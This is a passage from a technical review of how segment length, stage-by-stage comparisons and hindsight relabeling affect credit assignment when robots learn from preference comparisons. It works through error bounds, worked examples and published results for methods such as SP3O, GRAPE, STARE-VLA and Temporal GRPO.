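Cutting recordings into shorter segments doesn't always help identify which actions led to the preference. Suppose a person compares two 64-step recordings of a 7-joint arm. Both recordings pass through the same states, and only the wrist angle at the grasp matters. In the units of the earlier calculation, the useful part of CPL's update has a squared length of 1.27, while the random part has a squared length of 2 × 64 × 7 = 896.

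If we cut both recordings into eight clips of 8 steps and compare them pair by pair, only one of the eight comparisons concerns the grasp. In the other seven pairs the clips are equally good, so a person who has to choose will pick at random. Each pair adds 2 × 8 × 7 = 112 to the random part, which again totals 896, and the useful part is still 1.27. The person answers eight times as many questions about the same footage, and the update is no better.

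If the person can answer "no difference" and the learner drops those pairs, only the pair with the grasp remains, and the random part falls to 112.

The result also changes if each clip contains something worth judging. Suppose eight components matter equally, one in each clip. A verdict on the whole recording depends on their sum, so the useful part is 1.27 for all eight together. If each clip is judged separately, the useful part is 1.27 for each component, or about 10 in total, while the random part stays at 896. The useful part then equals the random part after about 90 pairs of recordings instead of 700. Short segments therefore help most when good and bad actions are spread throughout the recording, or when the judge can skip clips where nothing important happens.

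### A judge who has to guess the future

Assmus and colleagues studied the other side of the trade-off, the judge's limited view of the consequences. In the preference model behind their direct method, SP3O, a segment of L steps has the score

S = Σ γ^(k−1) r(s_k, a_k) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L)

The sum covers the rewards of the first L − 1 steps. Q̂ is the judge's guess at the return from the last action onward if the robot keeps following the policy that made the recording. The guess may be wrong by up to ν in either direction. If a clip ends with the hand approaching the handle, the judge has to imagine how the robot would finish at its current skill level.

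Unlike regret, this score depends on where a segment starts. With a penalty of one point per step and no discount, a segment of perfect actions scores −5 if it starts 5 steps from the finish and −15 if it starts 15 steps away, so the judge will almost always prefer the first. This is workable for SP3O because a segment's actions don't affect where it started. Over many segments, the undeserved credit from good starts and the undeserved blame from bad ones cancel out, although they make each update noisier.

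Each round of training begins with new recordings of the current policy. The algorithm cuts these recordings into segments, pairs them at random and puts each pair to M evaluators. If a share p of them prefer the first segment, the estimated difference in score is

D = log(p / (1 − p))

The algorithm then changes the policy to increase the average of

D × w1 × w2

Here w1 is the product of probability ratios over the first segment, comparing the policy in training with the one that made the recording. w2 is the same product for the second segment, but uses the policy from the previous update. SP3O clips each ratio to limit compounding in these products. It also uses every pair in reverse order, with the sign of D flipped.

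When a round begins, all the ratios are 1, so the gradient for a pair is D times the sum of ∇log π over the first segment. Every action in the segment again gets the same factor. SP3O therefore doesn't divide credit within a segment any more finely than CPL does, but it uses the size of the preference, whereas CPL uses only its direction.

Assmus and colleagues prove that these equal shares are right on average. They treat a segment as a short episode that starts in a state the policy typically visits and ends with a final reward equal to the true Q-value of the last action. Every action then has the same Q-value in the short episode as in the full task, and the policy visits each state equally often in both. The expected gradient is therefore the true policy gradient multiplied by 1 − γ^L, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The proof assumes that the policy has not changed since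 it made the recordings and that the judge's guesses are exact.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Their error bound shows what happens when the guesses aren't exact. Suppose the evaluators see N steps of behavior in total and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

The first term is sampling error. For a fixed N, longer segments mean fewer segments, so this term grows with the square root of segment length. The second term is the judge's error in predicting the future. The discount shrinks this error as the prediction moves further from the start of the segment.

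The table uses a discount of 0.99, so values lie between 0 and 100. The judge may be wrong by up to 20, and δ is 0.05.

| Segment length | Misjudgment term | Bound, N = 10,000 | Bound, N = 100,000 | Bound, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 21.9 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| 50 | 12.2 | 25.8 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
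| 200 | 2.7 | 29.9 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

With a budget of 10,000 steps, the bound is lowest for single steps, because sampling error grows faster than misjudgment shrinks as segments get longer. With 100,000 steps the best length in the table is 200, and with a million it is 400. A larger budget reduces sampling error, so longer segments can be used.

These lengths depend heavily on the discount. The misjudgment term takes 69 steps to halve at a discount of 0.99, but fewer than 7 at 0.9. Short segments are also more attractive when the judge is nearly always right about the future, since there is little misjudgment to reduce.

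The bound limits the error in estimating how good a policy is overall, not the error in crediting each action. A learner could estimate a policy's average return exactly and still be unable to tell whether the grasp or the approach was responsible for it. The formula also assumes that the learner observes each segment's score directly, so it leaves out the uncertainty from inferring score differences from a limited number of comparisons. It also omits the extra variance that probability ratios add once the policy has moved away from the one that made the recordings.

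### SP3O on simulated robots

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps on an ant, a half-cheetah and a swimmer in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They compared it with three direct methods that use whole trajectories: an online version of DPO, a pairwise version of PPO called P3O, and ZPG, which perturbs the policy at random and uses feedback on which version did better. Each method made 100 policy updates, and each result is an average over 100 training runs.

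The researchers varied episode length and measured the final reward per step. On the swimmer, SP3O improved with longer episodes while the three other methods got worse. On the half-cheetah, SP3O and P3O stayed level and the other two declined. On the ant, SP3O and online DPO improved. At the longest episode length, SP3O beat every other method on each robot with at least one of its three segment lengths.

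The comparison equalized the number of steps in the pairs but not the number of answers. With 1,000-step episodes, the 45 trajectory pairs for online DPO or P3O contain 90,000 steps, as do 900 pairs of 50-step segments or 9,000 pairs of 5-step segments. The simulated judge answered 50 times per pair, so each trajectory method received 2,250 answers per update, while SP3O with 5-step segments received 450,000. People could not supply that many, and Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get.

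The simulated judge also knew more than a person watching a clip would. The researchers based the guess Q̂ on the rewards that the robot actually collected after the segment ended, so the judge resembled a person who has seen what happened next but whose verdict counts only for the actions in the segment. This makes short segments look better than they would with people who see only the clip.

In a separate study on the half-cheetah, the researchers varied the segment length from 5 to 40 steps and the budget from one sixteenth to twice that of the main experiment. They averaged 4,000 training runs per setting. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts. This supports the direction of the prediction but not the particular lengths in the table, which go far beyond 40 steps. Variance from the probability ratios could also produce this pattern, since it is higher in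 long segments and averages out with more data.

### Ratings of single segments

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a related problem in which an episode of H steps is divided into m equal segments and the learner receives a rating for each one. In one version, a judge gives each segment a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. In the other, the learner sees the segment's total reward plus some noise.

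They measure performance by cumulative regret, the reward the learner loses over all its episodes compared with an optimal policy. (This is different from the regret of a segment in the preference model.) With yes-or-no ratings, their guarantee contains the factor

exp(H r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid nearly the same factor. If H r_max is 20, the factor is about 22,000 when the judge rates the whole episode and 7.4 when the judge rates five segments separately. Other parts of the lower bound grow with the square root of m, but this takes back only a factor of 2.2.

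The reason is again the flat ends of the logistic function. An episode with a total reward of 20 gets a thumbs down about twice in a billion ratings. If a better action raises the total to 21, the judge's answer will almost certainly be the same. For a segment with a total reward of 4, the same improvement raises the probability of a thumbs up from 0.982 to 0.993, a difference that several hundred ratings of each version could reveal.

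With numerical totals, the number of segments hardly matters. More segments give the learner more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel when the goal is to estimate the reward of a whole episode. Du and colleagues confirmed both results in small simulated problems with 100 steps per episode. Reducing the number of segments from 20 to 1 increased cumulative regret very sharply with yes-or-no ratings but barely changed it with totals.

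These results apply to ratings. Pairwise comparisons are less prone to the problem. Two segments with totals of 20 and 21 would both get a thumbs up, but in a direct comparison the better one wins 73 percent of the time. Comparisons have this problem only when the two totals differ greatly, which happens more often with long segments. The theory therefore gives some support for using shorter segments in comparisons too, but the exponential factor doesn't carry over directly.

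In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues extended the analysis to problems with too many states to list, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. They found the same contrast between yes-or-no ratings and totals.

They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode after seeing it. In their guarantee for yes-or-no ratings, each segment adds a term that grows exponentially with its length, so one long segment can outweigh all the others. Suppose an episode with H r_max = 20 has four segments. If each accounts for 5 of the 20, the square root of the sum of these terms is about 25. If one accounts for 11 and the others for 3 each, it is about 245. For a fixed number of segments, an equal split minimizes this part of the guarantee.

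In their simulations with four and six segments, equal splits also gave the lowest cumulative regret, which generally rose as the segments became more uneven. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments. Their result also doesn't rule out cutting at task events, such as a grasp, since people may find those clips easier to judge and the model doesn't include that effect.

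### Two experiments with PAWS

Taranovic and colleagues ran two experiments on segment length whose results seem to conflict. In the first, they varied the length of the compared segments on ten Meta-World tasks. When they weighted each action by its own learned score, success fell sharply once segments were longer than one step. Most of the drop occurred by about 16 steps, and success stayed low for longer segments. Success was much more stable when they gave each segment a single weight. This suggests that anyone who wants to use step scores should collect comparisons of very short segments.

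In the second experiment, they trained the Transformer on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments and left it unchanged. They then cut the recordings into shorter pieces for the policy update and weighted each piece by its total score. The last column of the table gives the correlation between an action's true quality and the total score of its piece. It uses the earlier example, in which every action in a recording has the same true quality and the errors in the step scores are four times as large as the differences in quality.

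| Length of pieces in the update | Success rate | Correlation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| 32 | 75.8% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 69.9% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 64.3% | 0.58 |

With 8-step pieces, success was almost as low as the 63 percent that Taranovic and colleagues got when they weighted every action separately.

The results are compatible because only the first experiment changed what the judge compared. When the judge compares 64-step segments, its verdicts test only the network's totals over 64 steps. The total for an 8-step piece is then partly a guess, and because it adds up fewer steps, fewer errors cancel out. Comparing 8-step segments tests the 8-step totals directly. Fine-grained scores can therefore become more accurate if the judge compares shorter segments, but not if the segments are cut up after the comparison.

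The first experiment doesn't show that people should judge very short segments. A simulated judge supplied the labels, and it could compare single actions as easily as long segments. Taranovic and colleagues also increased the number of comparisons as the segments got shorter, from 10,000 at 64 steps to 20,000 at 32, to keep the total amount of behavior roughly constant. They think a person would have too little context to judge single steps.

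Short windows can also fail when the scores are measured rather than learned. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) describes policies that train on recordings with quality labels and then receive a request for the best quality. On the Square task, labels for whole trajectories gave 84.3 percent success, while labels based on a window of 8 steps on either side of each action gave 48.0 percent. Combining the two gave 71.0 percent. The paper explains that a short window's score depends strongly on the stage of the task, so an arm inserting a part will score differently from one approaching it, even if both are doing well. Computing the labels separately for ten intervals of each trajectory didn't solve the problem.

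Other simulations mostly favor longer segments. Knox and colleagues created artificial preferences for segments of 1 to 20 steps and found that longer segments helped reward learning in three of four analyses, with effects from minor to large. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with different priorities, was tested with segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps and 300 questions per teacher. It did better with longer segments but still worked with short ones. However, when the number of questions is fixed, the judge also sees more behavior if the segments are longer.

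*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for its simulated comparisons because partial-return labels fit people's choices poorly on short segments. The paper acknowledges that shorter segments would make credit assignment easier.

### What people need to see

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) reports that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. People needed a while just to understand the situation in short clips, but with longer ones, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportionality held. They estimated that comparing whole trajectories would take about ten times as much human time per comparison. With single frames, they would have needed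 significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

Work outside robotics suggests how long this initial orientation takes. *PREFAB* (2026), a method for people who label their own emotional reactions, uses clips of at least 5 seconds. The paper cites evidence that viewers need at least 3 seconds to grasp the context of a scene, and that people usually report a feeling 1 to 3 seconds after it arises. It also reports that showing a preview before each clip can take more time than the clips save. Robot videos may be quicker to understand, since the camera, table and task stay the same from one clip to the next.

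Some preferences only show over a longer period. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used people's preferences between aggressive and timid driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where people judged full drives of 2,040 to 12,407 steps. The researchers then scored shorter pieces of the same drives with a measure of how well a reward function agrees with human preferences. Pieces of 500 steps or more gave results similar to the full drives, but shorter pieces reflected the preferences less well. Nobody judged the short pieces directly, so the experiment shows how much behavior is needed to reveal a driving style, but not how well people judge short clips.

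People may judge a long clip without watching all of it. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of generated music with 8,046 judgments, annotators often decided before they had heard a whole clip, and their listening time depended more on the difficulty of the choice than on the clip's length. If people judge robots this way, a loss that spreads credit over the whole segment will credit actions that the judge never watched. A labeling tool could record when each person stopped the video and leave out the remaining steps. In the music study, three annotators who judged 500 test pairs again matched the original labels only about 75 percent of the time.

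For robots, the available figures mainly cover total labeling time. In *FARPLS* (2024), a study of a tool that helps people compare robot trajectories, participants with a basic interface took about 22 minutes on average to label all their pairs, and those with the new tool took significantly longer. In both groups, the time per pair fell with practice, so a pilot that measures only the first few answers will overestimate the labeling time. In *RIME* (2024), people labeled clips of a simulated hopping robot during training. The labeling took about 5 minutes, but each person was occupied for about 20, mostly waiting for the training program.

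No published study seems to have measured how agreement among the same people changes with the length of the robot clips they are shown. Without that measurement, any value for the judge's error ν in the SP3O bound is a guess for any real task.

### Choosing a length for a particular robot

It makes sense to choose segment length in seconds first and then convert it to steps for the learning algorithm, because people comparing clips perceive duration rather than step count. Sixty-four steps last 6.4 seconds at ten actions per second, but only about 1.3 seconds at fifty. At the higher rate, a 6-second clip contains 300 steps, though many neighboring actions will be nearly identical.

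The next thing to measure is how long a mistake takes to become visible. If a bad grasp becomes visible 1.5 seconds after the gripper closes, a clip that includes the closing but ends before then will mislead the judge. The table uses this 1.5-second delay for an arm that chooses ten actions per second and a judge who has two hours. It assumes that each pair takes 6 seconds to get oriented and decide, plus the length of both clips, and that the clips are cut at random points.

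| Steps | Seconds per clip | Pairs in two hours | Minutes of footage judged | Clips with the closing that also show the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 947 | 25 | 0% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 783 | 42 | 6% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 581 | 62 | 53% |
| 64 | 6.4 | 383 | 82 | 77% |
| 128 | 12.8 | 228 | 97 | 88% |

Shortening the clips from 32 steps to 8 yields only 1.6 times as many verdicts, because the 6 seconds of overhead stay the same. None of the 8-step clips show the result of the grasp. Lengthening the clips from 32 steps to 64 shows the result more often but yields a third fewer verdicts, each spread over twice as many actions. For this arm, 32 to 64 steps seems a sensible range to test. Clips could be shorter for a task where mistakes, such as bumping into an obstacle, show immediately.

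Another option is to show the person more than the learner will credit. The person could watch 6 seconds while the loss includes only the first 3, much as SP3O's simulated judge took later rewards into account. The person would then be less likely to misjudge what the actions lead to, and no more actions would share the verdict. This saves no viewing time, though, and the person may base the verdict on a mistake in the part that the loss ignores. The instructions would have to ask the person to judge the first part in light of what followed.

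The choice of clip length also depends on how many comparisons are available. A method like CPL can't average out much noise with a few hundred comparisons, so it's reasonable to start with the shortest clips that people can judge reliably. Longer clips are worth testing when there are many more comparisons, as in the half-cheetah study. If the judge gives yes-or-no ratings and nearly every clip gets the same one, the clips are probably too long, or the robot's behavior varies too little to show up in the ratings.

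A small pilot can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Two people could judge the same pairs at 32 and at 64 steps, with "no difference" allowed as an answer, while the tool records how long each answer takes. About 125 pairs at each length are enough to distinguish 75 percent agreement from 85 percent. With 50 pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. If agreement is about the same at both lengths, the shorter clips are better because they take less time and each verdict covers fewer actions.

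## Does comparing a task stage by stage help?

A fixed-length clip can begin halfway through a grasp and stop before the lift. Many robot tasks divide more naturally into stages, each with its own goal. Stacking one block on another, for example, involves reaching the block, grasping it, carrying it across and placing it. If two recordings differ only in the placing, a learner that compares them stage by stage could in principle adjust only its evaluation of that stage.

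### One verdict for a whole episode

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, introduced trajectory-wise preference optimization, which applies DPO to whole episodes of a VLA. The reference policy is the VLA after supervised training on demonstrations, and the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ Σ log(π/π_ref) over the winner − Σ log(π/π_ref) over the loser ] )

Both episodes start from the same state and run to their end, so the loss mostly avoids the problem of differing start and end values that arises with segments.

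GRAPE divides tasks into stages, but only to choose which episodes to compare. A vision-language model proposes the stages, and a language model writes a cost function for each one, such as the distance to a target. The algorithm combines these costs with the episode's success or failure and the policy's log-probability for the episode into a score, then pairs the best of five attempts with the worst. The costs never enter the loss, but they still seem to help, since leaving them out of the score lowered average success in simulation from 43.1 to 36.8 percent.

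Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, restate the loss with each sum divided by the episode's length T:

q = (1/T) Σ log(π/π_ref)

L = −log σ( β (q_win − q_lose) )

Averaging keeps long episodes from saturating the loss, but every action in an episode still has the same weight.

Suppose two attempts at stacking a block each take 60 steps: 20 to reach it, 8 to grasp it, 20 to carry it and 12 to place it. The winner's block stays on the stack and the loser's falls off. Both robots did equally well until the placing stage. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so both scores are 0 and the shared factor is 0.5. With β at 1, each winning action has a weight of 0.5/60 in the update and each losing action a weight of −0.5/60. The loser's first 48 actions were sound, yet they receive 80 percent of the negative weight. The winner's early actions cancel some of it because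 both attempts began in the same state, but the two arms soon follow different paths.

### Cutting at task events

Xu and colleagues' remedy uses rules to detect when each stage ends. In a pick-and-place task, the reach ends when the gripper touches the object, the grasp ends when the object rises above a small height, and the carry ends when the object comes within a set distance of the goal. Placing succeeds when the gripper has released the object and it stays in the goal region. The learner compares reach with reach and grasp with grasp, and it compares a stage only if the robot completed the one before. If the robot never grasps the object in the losing attempt, the learner does not compare the winning attempt's carrying and placing.

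Without the cost term, which comes in below, the loss for K stages is

L = −(1/K) Σ log σ( β (q_win,k − q_lose,k) )

where q_win,k and q_lose,k are averages over the steps of stage k. In the stacking example, each stage now receives a quarter of the first update. The share for placing rises from 20 to 25 percent and the share for grasping from 13 to 25, while reaching and carrying each fall from 33 to 25.

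Comparing stage by stage changes less than it may seem, because each stage inherits its label from the whole episode. The reach in the losing episode is still labeled as losing, and 75 percent of the downward push still falls on sound actions. Aligning the stages does prevent some bad comparisons. Unlike RoDiF's step-by-step loss, the stage rules match the two grasps even if one arm arrives later.

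The stage loss also gives each stage its own factor. A decisive placing action shifts an average over 12 steps instead of 60, so the factor for placing responds more strongly when the policy improves at placing. But as with RoDiF's loss, training also continues on the comparisons that have no right answer, which here are those of the reach, grasp and carry.

Finer comparisons can do worse than coarse ones if their labels are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare GRAPE with a version of DPO that has a preference at every step. Across 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3 percent of the time and the step-wise version 39.3 percent. They attribute the difference to noise at individual steps.

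### What the cost term does

Xu and colleagues also want the loss to take into account how well the robot carried out each stage. They subtract a cost from each stage's score:

q̂ = q − λℓ

For reaching, ℓ is the average distance between the gripper and the object during the stage. For carrying and placing, it is the average distance between the object and its goal. The number λ sets how much the cost matters.

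The cost depends only on the recording, so it has no gradient with respect to the policy. It can't make a clean grasp more likely directly. All it can do is change the factor that multiplies the comparison:

1 − σ( β (q_win − q_lose) + βλ (ℓ_lose − ℓ_win) )

If the winner's stage was cleaner, ℓ_lose − ℓ_win is positive and the factor shrinks, so a clearer win gets less weight. Suppose the block averaged 2 centimeters from its goal during the winner's placing and 12 centimeters during the loser's, and βλ is 10 per meter. The cost term adds 1 inside the parentheses, and the factor for placing falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the winner had been messier by the same amount, the factor would be 0.73.

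Xu and colleagues describe the opposite aim of concentrating the updates on stages where the two trajectories differ most. A loss from language modeling does this by reversing the sign. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) starts from the observation that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not its strength. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the method subtracts an offset inside the sigmoid, and this offset grows with the quality gap. The policy then has to separate the pair by a wider margin before the factor falls.

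The table applies both signs to the stacking example, assuming equal costs in the first three stages. It gives each stage's percentage share of the first update.

| Stage | Steps | Whole-trajectory loss (averaged) | Stage loss, no costs | Stage loss, published sign | Stage loss, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20 | 33 | 25 | 28 | 22 |
| Grasp | 8 | 13 | 25 | 28 | 22 |
| Carry | 20 | 33 | 25 | 28 | 22 |
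| Place | 12 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 33 |

The published sign gives the only stage that went wrong a smaller share than it had in the whole-trajectory loss. The practical effect may be small, because with β and λ both at 1, a 10-centimeter gap lowers the factor only from 0.50 to 0.475. Xu and colleagues didn't test the stage loss without its cost term, so their results can't show whether that term helped or hurt.

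The cost is also a doubtful measure of quality. An arm that moves steadily from 30 centimeters to 5 centimeters from the object has an average distance of about 17.5 centimeters. If it then hovers at 5 centimeters for as long as the approach took, the average falls to about 11, so hesitating near the object makes the reach score better.

### Results from 50 pairs per task

Xu and colleagues tested the stage loss on two sets of simulated tasks. In SimplerEnv, a WidowX arm puts a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate, one block on another, and an eggplant in a basket. In ManiSkill3, a Franka arm stacks cubes, pushes and pulls a cube, and stands a peg upright. The two starting VLAs were OpenVLA, which predicts actions as tokens, and pi-0.5, a flow policy. Each task had 50 pairs of trajectories, labeled automatically by reward. The table gives average success rates in percent; the last three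 columns are for methods that also learn by practicing in the simulator.

| Benchmark and model | Supervised only | GRAPE | Stage comparisons | Online RL | Online RL with stage rewards | Stage comparisons, then online RL with stage rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, OpenVLA | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 | 92.5 | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| SimplerEnv, pi-0.5 | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
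| ManiSkill3, OpenVLA | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| ManiSkill3, pi-0.5 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 89.9 |

(For supervised pi-0.5 on ManiSkill3, the paper prints an average of 25.6, but its four task rates average 24.6.)

Stage comparisons beat GRAPE in all four rows, by 3 to 8 points. With pi-0.5, whole-trajectory comparisons made the policy worse than supervised training alone, while stage comparisons made it slightly better. The largest gain, on SimplerEnv with OpenVLA, comes mostly from block stacking, where success rose from 22.7 to 43.7 percent. The other three tasks gained between 1 and 7 points.

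The smaller gains over supervised training are less certain. Xu and colleagues evaluated each preference-trained policy every 1,000 steps during its 50,000 steps of training and reported the best version. With 300 test episodes per task, the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 3 points above their average by chance. They don't describe selecting the supervised policies this way. Both preference methods had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer.

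GRAPE did much better in its own experiments, where one round of training raised success on familiar SimplerEnv tasks from about 28 to 43 percent. Zhang and colleagues recorded the policy they were training and picked pairs from those recordings by score. Xu and colleagues took their SimplerEnv pairs from recordings of another model, Octo, whose mistakes may have been less like OpenVLA's. Their test therefore compares two losses on the same pairs and is only weak evidence about the full GRAPE procedure.

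### Where in the task the gains appear

If the stage loss assigns credit better, performance should improve in the difficult stages. Xu and colleagues measured how often a policy completes each stage after completing the earlier ones, both in block stacking and in standing the peg upright. The largest gains over whole-trajectory training were in grasping and in the final placing or uprighting.

Their SimplerEnv results also include how often the arm grasped the object at all, which allows a rougher check across all four tasks. The last column divides the average success rate by the average grasp rate.

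| Model | Training | Grasped (%) | Succeeded (%) | Succeeded after a grasp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Supervised only | 67.8 | 41.7 | 61 |
| OpenVLA | GRAPE | 72.3 | 43.9 | 61 |
| OpenVLA | Stage comparisons | 83.0 | 51.6 | 62 |
| pi-0.5 | Supervised only | 85.7 | 57.1 | 67 |
| pi-0.5 | GRAPE | 79.3 | 53.6 | 68 |
| pi-0.5 | Stage comparisons | 79.6 | 60.5 | 76 |

With OpenVLA, nearly all of the average gain came from grasping more often. The exception was block stacking, where the success rate after a grasp also rose, from 43 percent with GRAPE to 56 percent. With pi-0.5, the policy grasped less often than after supervised training but finished the task more often once it had the object. So the stage loss doesn't consistently improve the same part of the task.

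Part of the gain may come from how the loss weights actions rather than from better credit assignment. Because the loss averages within each stage and then weights the stages equally, each action in a short stage counts more. In the stacking example, each grasping action counts almost twice as much as in the averaged whole-trajectory loss, and each reaching action counts a quarter less. Grasping is short and difficult in many tasks, so this shift could help even if the stage labels added no information. A control with the same weights but one verdict per trajectory would separate the two effects.

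### Online learning with far more data

The online methods in the results table reach 80 to 98 percent in most rows, far above any method that learns only from the recorded pairs, but they also use much more data. Fifty pairs of SimplerEnv episodes contain at most 6,000 steps, as many as the online learner collects for a single update. Its whole run takes 600,000 steps, or 10,000 full-length attempts.

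The budgets differ because the methods suit different situations. A simulator can reset itself and detect success automatically, so extra attempts take only computing time. On a real robot, 10,000 attempts at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene between attempts. The online learner also trains on the results of its own latest actions, while the recorded pairs stay fixed throughout training. The table therefore doesn't show that comparisons are a weaker signal than rewards, which would take a test with equal numbers of steps.

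Stage information also helped the online learner. Xu and colleagues added a reward at each step for progress within the current stage, such as bringing the gripper closer to the object. This made little difference on easy tasks, but with OpenVLA it raised success from 64 to 93 percent on cube stacking and from 32 to 90 percent on the peg task. Removing the extra reward from just the last stage of either task lowered success by more than 20 percent.

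Training on stage comparisons before the online phase added another 3 to 7 points. This suggests that a small preference dataset can be useful even when a simulator is available, though nobody has tested whether whole-trajectory comparisons would work as well.

### Credit from the outcome of each stage

The rules that split an episode also record whether the robot completed each stage, so a learner can use each stage's own outcome instead of the whole episode's label. Zhou and colleagues use these outcomes in Temporal GRPO, which learns from both success and failure. For each stage, they compare only the attempts that entered it, and they skip the stage if those attempts all had the same outcome. In the stacking pair, both robots completed the first three stages, so all the credit and blame would go to the placing.

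Suppose a robot attempts a task eight times. In two attempts it fails to grasp the block, in four it drops the block while placing it, and in two it succeeds. Standard GRPO, which scores whole attempts, gives every action in the six failures a credit of −0.58. Temporal GRPO gives +0.58 for the grasp and −0.71 for the placing in each of the four attempts where the robot drops the block.

On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks, Temporal GRPO succeeded 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for whole-attempt credit. Counting attempts that never reached a stage as failures at that stage lowered success to 92.5 percent, which supports Xu and colleagues' rule of comparing a stage only after the previous one succeeded. The same idea would be easy to try with preference pairs by dropping every stage that both robots completed. The learner would lose any information about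 which of two successful reaches was better, but a failed placement would no longer count against the reach before it.

*PACE* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to short stretches within a stage. It trains a network on camera images to estimate the current stage and the progress within it, along with the number of steps still needed plus a penalty for failure. If this last estimate falls from 40 to 25 over 10 steps, those steps earn a credit of 40 − (10 + 25) = 5. On LIBERO-Long, this raised success to 83.3 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for an earlier method that lacked the stage and progress estimates. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, the success rates were 81.8 and 66.5 percent.

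Song and colleagues also avoid using negative credit until the average success rate exceeds about 50 percent, because suppressing low-credit actions earlier could remove rare but useful ones. Until then, the policy imitates all the recorded actions and gives extra weight to those with high credit. Pairwise losses such as GRAPE's lower the probability of the losing actions from the first update.

### When the stages are hard to define

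All these methods need a way to detect where a stage ends. Xu and colleagues' rules require the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, the object's size, and signals for contact and release. The peg task also needs the object's orientation. A simulator provides all of this exactly. Zhou and colleagues also read it from the simulator, but only during training. On their real robot, Song and colleagues had people mark the stage boundaries, which adds back some of the labor that comparisons are supposed to save.

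GRAPE's real-robot experiments used vision models to find the relevant points in the camera images. Errors matter less in GRAPE than in a stage loss, because a misplaced boundary can only change which trajectories the algorithm pairs. In a stage loss, a boundary placed a few steps late puts the closing of the gripper in the wrong comparison.

Cloth is harder still, because a half-folded shirt has no single position or orientation to measure. *SARM* describes a model that predicts the stage and the progress within it from video. The model is trained on demonstrations that people have divided into subtasks with short descriptions. It can handle folding a T-shirt, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *SARM2* that accurate models of this kind need new annotations for every task.

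Some tasks have no fixed order. A robot can wipe a table in any direction, and it can start clearing one with any of several objects. Zhou and colleagues list branching, repeated stages and recovery as limits of their method. The lost grip in the earlier drawer example poses the same problem, because if the rule ends the grasping stage at the first firm hold, the slip and the second grasp both count as part of the pull.

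## What does relabeling recorded segments in hindsight add?

Stage rules add facts about a recording that the person's verdict leaves out, such as when the grasp ended. Hindsight relabeling also adds information to a recording after the fact, but the name covers four different practices. Researchers may attach the goal that the robot actually reached, the policy that chose the actions, the future that followed each action, or a predicted verdict on segments that nobody has compared. (Hindsight PRIOR, from *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), does something else again: it estimates which states mattered.)

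### The goal the robot actually reached

Relabeling in hindsight goes back to *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, a hockey player's shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, but the shot would have scored if the net had been farther right. The method therefore stores each recorded step with the original goal and again with a goal the robot did reach, and recomputes the reward. This is valid because the goal affects what the robot does but not how the world responds. In a puzzle where each action flips one bit and the goal is a target pattern, a standard algorithm solved patterns of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it. Relabeling also let a simulated arm learn to push, slide and lift objects from rewards that indicated only success or failure.

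A comparison is harder to relabel because the preference applies to the original goal. Suppose a person prefers segment A to segment B as an attempt to open a drawer, and in B the arm knocks a cup to the left. If the learner changes the goal to "move the cup left", it needs a new preference, which it can compute only if it can automatically test whether the cup moved left.

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) treats goal relabeling as a special case of asking which task a recorded trajectory was good for. The answer is less clear when the task is a trade-off, such as speed against smoothness. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a robot doesn't reach a weighting of several objectives the way it reaches a goal. The trade-off it happened to achieve is only a noisy substitute for that weighting.

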